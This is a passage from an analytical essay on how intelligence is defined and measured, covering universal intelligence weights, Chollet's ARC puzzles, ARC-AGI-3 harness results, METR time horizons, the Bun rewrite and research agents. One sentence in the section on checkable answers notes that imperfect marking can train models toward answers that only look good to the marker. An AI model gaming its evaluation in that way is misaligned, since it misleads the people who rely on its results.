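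A rare result can be easy to produce, though. A reader gave the example of writing ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so producing either counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, yet a few lines of code can do it. Writing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song is much harder, although far more strings qualify. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once, and that a mind trying strings at random would find it harder than the song. He is right, but seeing the short program is surely part of intelligence, so the number of bits measures the achievement better than the ability behind it.

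The main difference between Yudkowsky's definition and Legg and Hutter's is that his includes efficiency. He included it so that natural selection would not look as intelligent as people. Evolution has produced remarkable organisms, but it had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments, and he thinks human engineers with the same opportunities would do far better. François Chollet, another AI researcher, makes the efficient learning of new skills central to his definition. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. The rat is a good counterexample to simply dividing performance by resources, but leaving resources out altogether makes intelligence very similar to power.

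The economist Robin Hanson also objected that dividing by the resources used makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that the method was naive. There is no fixed rate for converting computing time into memory, and the thousand memories that go into one essay are not interchangeable units. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some minds rank above others but many pairs can't be ranked.

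### How the weights decide the ranking

There is also no fixed way to weigh different kinds of success against each other. Suppose there are only two environments, puzzles and disputes. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 on puzzles and 0.2 on disputes, and agent B expects 0.3 and 0.9. If K is 2 for puzzles and 4 for disputes, the weights (2^−K) are 1/4 and 1/16. A then scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.2375, and B scores 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/16 = 0.131. If we swap the two values of K, B leads by 0.244 to 0.106, although neither agent has changed. B leads slightly when the two values are equal, but A leads if the description of puzzles is one bit shorter.

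K depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the program. For example, a description of chess is short on a machine with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translating program, so changing the machine changes K by no more than the length of a translator. That makes the choice of machine harmless for many purposes, but K is an exponent here, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

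Legg and Hutter admitted that a change of machine could alter the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. They take an AIXI built for one reference machine and construct an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with AIXI's first action, but gives full reward forever to an agent that starts with any other. Another reference machine can be chosen to give this environment 99 per cent of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

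A similar construction makes almost any behaviour score as highly intelligent. Suppose an environment gives normal rewards as long as the agent follows a fixed routine, and no rewards ever again once it deviates. If the measure gives this environment enough weight, the routine scores close to the maximum, even if it consists of doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

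Such weights can also harm an agent that uses them as its own beliefs about the world. A system that only predicts recovers after a limited number of extra mistakes, whichever machine its designer chose. An agent that has to act may never recover, because it avoids actions that it wrongly expects to be disastrous and so never learns that it was wrong.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are contrived, but it is hard to define a natural one. Markus Müller tried by calculating how easily machines can imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection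 by rejecting Occam's razor as a reason for the weights, though it welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments.

Dropping the weights would not help because, according to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter escape this result only because their weights are unequal. Leike and Hutter's examples prove that the formula can't determine the weights, and someone who cares more about disputes than puzzles may have good reasons to choose different ones. But the examples use extreme weights, so they don't prove that sensible people would rank agents very differently.

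### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept nearly the same definition, the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, but deny that it yields a single non-arbitrary scale. Suppose we sorted all cognitive tasks into types, gave each type a weight and calculated that a system had an intelligence of 3.56. Somebody else could sort and weight the tasks just as plausibly and get a very different number. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, so a scale without vision would omit a large part of human cognition, but nobody can say how much weight vision should get relative to verbal puzzles.

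They build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far surpasses people at some tasks and falls well below them at others. Her examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, which had superhuman skills but struggled with counting. Later models may overcome weaknesses like this, but her main point is about the path AI will take. She argues that a savant system would have to lose some of its skills to match a normal human, so the many people who expect machines to become humanlike before they become superhuman could be caught off guard if they are waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning.

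Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it doesn't. It can be familiar outwardly, in what it does, or inwardly, in how it does it. Strange systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will mislabel it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see, though some critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which people don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

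They argue persuasively that no scale is uniquely correct. But a single number leaves out less when abilities correlate strongly. If agents that were good at puzzles were nearly always good at settling disputes too, most weightings would rank agents similarly. They rely partly on Howard Gardner for the claim that human abilities correlate poorly, and the positive manifold counts against him. Machines' abilities may not correlate in the same way as people's, so a scale that works tolerably well for one group may work badly for the other.

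### Whether generality is worth its price

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, raised a more practical doubt in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He suggested that it might be very hard to make one system highly capable in many domains. Part of his evidence was that AI had mastered chess and a television quiz and could steer cars, while there had been very little progress toward general intelligence. That evidence is much weaker now that a single language model can do a wide variety of tasks.

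Armstrong also thought that humans were poor general intelligences. We would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of complicated, randomly chosen programs, so we would probably score very low on the scale that AIXI tops. Legg and Hutter had wondered about this too, since so much of the brain specialises in processing input from the senses. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict such programs, and that people have learned hundreds or thousands of specialities, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never prepared them. This is a good reply, and it also suggests that the environments people care about are a small and unusual part of E.

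Armstrong used a simple model to show how specialists could be more powerful than generalists. Every system has a score from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. Suppose that systems with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided one is the most powerful. Joining specialists together might not help. In his example, combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205.

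These effort requirements are assumptions, and the conclusion depends on them. If the same effort could produce (14, 14, 14), the generalist would win with 2,744. Armstrong remained convinced that general intelligence is possible. His model still illustrates that social and scientific ability can both fit one definition even if improving one doesn't improve the other.

### Comparisons that hold on any weights

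Some rankings don't depend on the weights. Suppose agent C can expect 0.9 on both puzzles and disputes. C is at least as good as A and B in each environment and better than each of them in one, so it ranks above both on any positive weights. The ranking of A and B still depends on the weights. This partial ordering lets us call one agent more intelligent than another without claiming that intelligence is a single quantity.

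The ordering covers fewer pairs of agents as the number of environments grows. If scores in ten environments were independent and there were no ties, the probability that one of two randomly chosen agents would lead in all ten would be only 1/512. Positive correlations between scores make this more likely, so we should expect to be able to rank more pairs of people on school subjects than on largely unrelated abilities.

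No agent dominates another across all computable environments, meaning that it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter had proved that no agent dominates AIXI, but Leike and Hutter prove that the same is true of every agent, so this property does not set AIXI apart. Suppose one agent did dominate another. There would be a situation in which the two would act differently and the first would do better. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that leads both agents to that situation, then gives full reward for ever if the agent takes the second agent's action and nothing if it takes any other. The second agent does better in this environment, so the first does not dominate it.

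To keep the partial ordering, we have to restrict the environments, perhaps to those that people actually meet. This is also a choice, but it is easier to agree on than exact weights. People who disagree about whether puzzles or disputes matter more can still agree that both should be included, and then they must agree that C is more intelligent than A and B. But if the mathematician can't settle the villagers' quarrel and the mediator can't follow the proof, the definition applies to both but ranks neither above the other.

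## Solving problems that are already set

The mathematician knows before she starts what would count as success, because her colleague has stated the conjecture and other mathematicians can check a proof. In the 1950s the American researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began to treat solving such problems as a kind of search. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, lists the parts of a problem as Simon described them in 1973: a starting state, a set of permitted moves that turn one state into another, and a definite test of whether the solver has reached the goal. The states together make up the problem space, and solving the problem means finding a path through it to a state that passes the test.

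In an old puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. If he leaves the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage, the first eats the second. A state specifies which bank each of the four is on, so there are 16 states, 10 of them safe. A move is one crossing, and the goal test is whether all four are on the far bank.

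Suppose the farmer follows two rules of thumb: leave as much as possible on the far bank, and never recreate an earlier arrangement. His only safe first crossing is with the goat. He returns alone and fetches the wolf (the cabbage would do as well). Following the first rule, he would now go back alone, but then the wolf would eat the goat. Taking the wolf back would recreate an earlier arrangement, so he has to take the goat back, even though this seems to undo his progress. He then leaves the goat on the near bank, takes the cabbage over, returns alone and fetches the goat. That makes seven crossings, the fewest possible.

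Rules of thumb don't guarantee success, but most problem spaces are too big to search without them. If every chess position offered 30 moves, looking six moves ahead would mean examining 729 million (30⁶) sequences.

### When the goal or the description is missing

Chess and the river puzzle are well-defined problems, because the rules fix the moves and anyone can recognise a solution. Flooding in Venice, one of Roitblat's examples, is an ill-defined problem, and so is how to live. Venice could raise its buildings or put barriers across the entrance to the lagoon, or governments could try to slow climate change. Nobody has a complete list of the possible moves, their effects may take decades to appear, and people may disagree about whether a result solves the problem.

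Without a goal test, a searcher doesn't know when to stop. Rules of thumb also fail, because the searcher can't judge whether a move has brought the solution closer. People usually substitute a well-defined problem, such as finding the cheapest barrier that would hold back a three-metre tide. A computer can help with that, but someone still has to decide to look for a barrier.

Roitblat complains that reports of AI's successes tend to leave out this human contribution. He cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, which compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could use the model. The researchers had spent a long time refining the instructions they gave the model when it worked alone, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes. He thinks the study really compared good instructions with bad ones.

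Other problems, which psychologists call insight problems, have a clear goal test but are hard to solve by search until the solver describes them differently. In one, the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chequered board after two opposite corners, both red, are removed. Trying arrangements could take a very long time, since even the full board has over 12 million coverings. Counting colours shows that the task is impossible, because every domino covers one black square and one red, and the board now has 32 black squares and 30 red ones. The same argument works for larger boards, whereas a failed search would settle the question only for this one.

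Craig Kaplan and Simon compared solving an insight problem to groping for a diamond in a huge dark room and then deciding to look for the light switch instead. Looking for the switch is also a search, in which the solver tries different descriptions of the problem. This suggests that a step-by-step procedure could solve insight problems in general, although Roitblat thinks none can. The search for a description is harder, because the solver can seldom tell whether a wrong description is nearly right.

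He also claimed that current AI models could only report insights that people had already published. This now looks doubtful. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The model can't have copied a proof that nobody had found, though a proof need not involve a new way of describing the problem.

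### Intelligence as efficient learning

A correct answer doesn't show how much help the solver had. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things. Deep Blue got its skill from its engineers, and Chollet attributes the intelligence behind that skill to them too.

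He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Value is how much we care about the task.
- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge or from the simplest program that was perfect in training.
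- Priors are the share of the solution that the system had at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale.

A system's intelligence is its average score over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two learners both start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.4. The first needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. The first counts as more intelligent because it needed less experience to reach the same skill.

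Legg and Hutter's example of the clever rat doesn't count against this definition, because the formula measures information and ignores brain size. Chollet treats efficient use of computing power, time and energy as separate matters. He also gives up on an absolute scale. Someone has to choose the tasks and their values, and he chooses tasks that matter to people. That seems the right response to the problem of weights in Legg and Hutter's measure, though people with different priorities can still rank two systems differently. As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the score exactly, so the formula can only guide the design of a test.

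Chollet's definition counts stored knowledge against a system, which is odd if we mainly want problems solved. AlphaGo combined a neural network, which immediately suggested good moves based on the games in its training, with a search that worked out what would follow from them. This division between stored knowledge and reasoning is much like the one between crystallised and fluid ability in people. AlphaGo played better with both. Its developers also trained the network on games the program had played against itself, so the results of reasoning became stored knowledge. Chollet's definition is better for predicting how a system will cope with something new than how many familiar problems it can solve.

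### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this kind of learning. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three attempts to get the size and every cell right. The tasks use no words and assume only a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which Chollet takes to be roughly innate in people. He kept 200 of the tasks private so that nobody could prepare for them.

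The winner of a 2020 competition used brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20 per cent of the problems. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent, and 90.4 per cent on a harder sequel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The models may not have learned the rules as efficiently as people do. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that they had practised, perhaps on millions of similar puzzles, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think identified the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours, but the model's instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. If the Foundation is right, much of the skill came from experience, which Chollet's formula would count against the models. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt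 about whether a model that solves a puzzle can also reuse the rule in closely related ones.

The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. This is harder than an ordinary set problem, but it is still well defined, because the designers have fixed the goal, even though they hide it from the player.

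Each level's score is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the AI's number of actions, and later levels count for more. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. An AI that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. A system that finished every level with a quarter more actions than the baseline would score 64 per cent, so a system can score in the sixties without failing any games.

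The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, meaning only that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### The scores in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's newest model, and 99.9 per cent when that model used a different harness.

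A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it remembers. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it selected. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserved Astra's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In July, OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol was losing its private reasoning after every action, and its oldest moves once the record grew too long, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

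With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4 per cent at every setting from medium upwards. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. Being able to build on earlier work evidently helped far more than thinking harder about each move.

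Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another, presumably because its strategy suited only the first. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. This is a sensible distinction. As TNW points out, the 62.7 per cent is the right figure to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The 99.9 per cent is arguably fairer for comparison with people, since the human players could remember what they had just been thinking. ARC Prize nevertheless says it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

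Progress in mathematics has also been fast. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best models could solve very few of its problems. Astra has now scored 97.6 per cent, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*.

### Why checkable answers speed up training

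A computer can compare an answer with the correct one in a fraction of a second. Developers can therefore have a model attempt a huge number of problems, mark every attempt automatically, and adjust the model so that the reasoning behind its successes becomes more likely. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions for automating a field in this way: the model must already know enough about the field, and there must be an exact measure of correctness. Mathematics meets the second condition unusually well. In other work, results can take much longer. Nobody knows whether a pump repair has worked until the pump gets through a rainy season, and it may take ten years to see whether an agreement over pasture has worked, so a model that had to wait for such results would have very few to learn from.

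Besides slow feedback, unreliable marking is a difficulty because training can then reward answers that merely look good to the marker. Even exact marking of the final answer will sometimes reward a lucky guess or a faulty argument.

Training of this kind may also improve a narrower ability than the scores suggest. Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on Witness, his private benchmark of puzzle games, and it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his results can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

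### Is problem-solving a distinct kind?

Thorndike's anecdotes about the asylum chess player and the executive who failed mathematics are some evidence that people can be good at solving set problems without having the other abilities, and can have the others without being good at set problems. Machines have mostly shown the first pattern. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. A machine that built things or settled quarrels well but failed at set problems would be much stronger evidence that these abilities are separate.

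Gaps between a machine's scores can also close quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reported that language models scored above 90 per cent in many categories of a knowledge test but below 20 per cent on ARC's harder sequel. It concluded that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning were "orthogonal", or independent. A gap in one direction does not show that two abilities are independent, and within months Claude Opus 5 had passed 90 per cent on the sequel.

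The argument from mechanism is better. Search needs a goal test, and removing the test disables search even if the solver is otherwise unchanged. But search is also useful in the other kinds of achievement. Once an engineer has decided which pump to repair, finding the fault is close to a set problem. A mediator who knows exactly what each village would accept can search for terms that satisfy both. Problem-solving therefore looks like part of building and making peace, which also require deciding what to make or finding out what others want.

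It is easier to give everyone the same aim here than anywhere else, because the question sets it. Knowledge and resources are harder to equalise. In July 2026, a harness that kept erasing GPT-5.6 Sol's thoughts caused much of the contrast between its seemingly brilliant mathematics and its seemingly hopeless play at simple games. Researchers can correct for memory by changing a setting, but to correct for practice they need to know what a model trained on, and Anthropic has not explained how Opus 5 got so much better at the games.

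## Building things that work

A builder has to decide what to make, as the engineer did with her pumps, then split the work into parts, test them in real conditions and fix what fails. Part of the skill is hard to write down. All of this mattered in the 1903 race to fly, which the better-funded side lost.

### The Wrights and Langley

Samuel Langley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the one used by Wilbur and Orville Wright, who were bicycle mechanics. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, attributes the Wrights' success and Langley's failure partly to their designs. Langley designed an aeroplane that would keep itself level. The Wrights knew that a bicycle stays up only because the rider keeps correcting it, so they built an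 unstable aeroplane and gave the pilot controls to keep it balanced.

Wilbur Wright split the problem of flight into wings, engine and balance. He thought other people had made good progress on the first two, so the brothers began with balance and flew gliders, which need no engine. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published figures, so they built a wind tunnel and tested as many as 200 wing shapes. The 1902 glider lifted well but sometimes slid sideways into the sand, and they corrected this by making its fixed tail movable. When the propeller shafts cracked in late 1903, Orville went home to Ohio to make stronger ones, and the brothers flew on 17 December.

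Langley ran tests too, and his unmanned models had flown well since 1896. But an exact copy four times as long has 16 times the wing area and 64 times the weight, so a design that works as a model may not work at full size. His full-size aeroplane fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again in December, with a pilot who had never flown. Langley blamed the launching catapult and may have been partly right. Even so, his method gave him two expensive trials of the whole machine, while the Wrights had learned from hundreds of cheap glides.

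### Knowing how

Wilbur Wright once asked dozens of cyclists how they turned left. They had been doing it correctly for years, but nearly all of them wrongly said that they turned the handlebar to the left. A cyclist first turns it slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first. A person can also consult a rule well or badly. If doing it well required consulting a second rule, consulting that one well would require a third, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act.

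Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a cyclist knows of a certain way of riding that it is a way to ride, even if she can only describe it as "like this". They may be right about what knowledge is, but a beginner at building still has to learn by practising, because "like this" doesn't tell him what to do.

### How much the builder owes to everyone else

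Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that we give individual builders too much credit. Inventions mostly recombine ideas already in circulation, which is why several people often invent the same thing, as happened with calculus and the telephone. In their account, innovation depends on how many people exchange ideas, how well connected they are and how differently they think. They cite a study by Winkler and colleagues of American patents from 1880 to 1940, in which people with the same surname produced more patents if they lived in more diverse counties. Too much contact can lead a population to settle on an inferior design early. More than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but electric cars largely vanished from American roads after Ford's Model T arrived in 1908.

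The Wrights fit this account well. Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian in 1899 to ask what people already knew about flight, and the answer included Langley's work. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes the opposing view that things get invented because some person sits down and racks his brain. Henrich and Muthukrishna quote him as an example of the error, but he has a point. Langley had the same culture to draw on, and more money. Accumulated knowledge explains why several people were close to flying in 1903 and nobody was in 1703, but not why the Wrights succeeded and Langley didn't. Multiple invention shows that no single genius was indispensable, but the inventors may all have been unusually able.

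### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how much work they can do unaided, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act over many steps, then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

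Suppose a model succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The odds are then 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour. Its 50 per cent horizon is four hours, and its 80 per cent horizon is one hour. Both horizons measure the length of the task, and the model itself usually takes much less time.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest in the collection. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable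 for this reason.

In November, METR released a new version with much longer tasks, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand but fits the earlier trend.

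These tasks are closer to building than exam-style benchmarks are, because an agent may have to debug a system in which each repair exposes another fault. But someone else has decided what to make, and a program can check the result. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of further differences from real work: the agents work alone, rarely face tight resource limits and seldom face serious consequences for mistakes. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on the messy work those companies do. A time horizon of a week is therefore strong evidence about long, well-specified tasks but weak evidence about an agent's ability to run a project.

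### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of fixing crashes and leaks caused by mishandled memory. Bun was written in Zig, which leaves much of that handling to the programmer, whereas Rust rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days while he supervised alone.

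Sumner made the main design decisions, which were to use Rust, convert everything at once and keep the old structure. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, and he had the instructions changed. At the peak, about 64 copies were running. Some wrote code, and others saw only the changes and looked for reasons they were wrong.

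According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Claude needed about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors that initially stopped the new code from compiling. It then kept fixing the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The tests and the old program specified unusually exactly what the new code had to do, so much of the job had become solving a problem that was already defined.

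The description was still incomplete. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a placeholder that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

Sumner estimates that the work cost $165,000 and would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so the comparison deserves some caution. The result is widely used, though. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

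### More code, few more products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180 per cent more commits (saved bundles of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more releases (versions packaged for users).

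Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links, meaning human stages such as reviewing code that limit everything before them. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number describes how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another, and it is zero for things that can't replace each other at all, such as car bodies and sets of wheels. For a single stage with two equally weighted inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

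output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the AI's contribution and H is the human's. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output to 1.21, and an infinite amount of A would raise it only to 1.26. Under these assumptions, a developer who wants more output will soon gain far more from faster reviewing than from more code.

The four app stores that Demirer and colleagues examined had mostly gained new apps faster since mid-2025, but total use of new apps hadn't risen. Many of the apps may have been poor, or good ones may take time to find users. The researchers say their data can't distinguish the two explanations. They also lack data on most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

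### A missing ability or a bottleneck

This gap between output and useful products may exist because building requires an ability that the models lack, or because building is ordinary problem-solving that has to wait for reviewers, materials, money and customers.

Mukunda favours the bottleneck explanation, and his main example is the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have built it.

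The figures show that brilliant physicists could not have made a bomb by thinking alone. But how much a task cost is a poor measure of how much intelligence it took. Nobody had built such plants before, and getting them to work took a lot of ingenuity from chemists, engineers and managers. Most of the 80 per cent paid for building, so the example is at least as good evidence for the importance of builders as for bottlenecks.

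A better test is to remove the bottlenecks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, plus computing power for experiments. It never had to wait for a human. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

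The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial data sets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar results.

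Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But neither a lack of resources nor waiting for humans can explain why an agent would stop early with a paper its own reviewers had rejected. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result from METR's November tests, in which models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

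Bottlenecks matter as well, and people can get round some of them by supplying the judgement themselves. METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's own AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 on a capability index, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model said they thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 12 is an informal estimate and the 1.9 covers a year in which the tools kept changing. We would still expect a gap that large if much of the extra work did not lead to better models. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop progress.

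### Is building a distinct kind?

GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of problem-solving without building. It has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it failed at a research question that human researchers had turned into a paper. Producing a paper is like building a physical device in that researchers have to decide what is worth producing and fix what doesn't work.

It is harder to find people who build well but are bad at solving problems. The Wright brothers had no high-school diplomas, but their wind tunnel work shows that they were good at solving problems. A boatbuilder who follows methods refined over many generations may make an excellent canoe that he could never have designed. If Henrich and Muthukrishna are right, much of human technology is like this. But the boatbuilder inherited most of the solution, so we can't learn much from his example about how ability differs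 among people with the same knowledge.

The mechanisms of building and problem-solving overlap heavily. Claude could rebuild Bun because Sumner had decided what to make and the old tests could show whether the new version worked. The research agents had to judge what would be good enough, and did it badly. This judgement and the practical skill that comes from handling real things are the best candidates for separate abilities. But mathematicians also need this judgement to choose their problems, so it isn't unique to builders.

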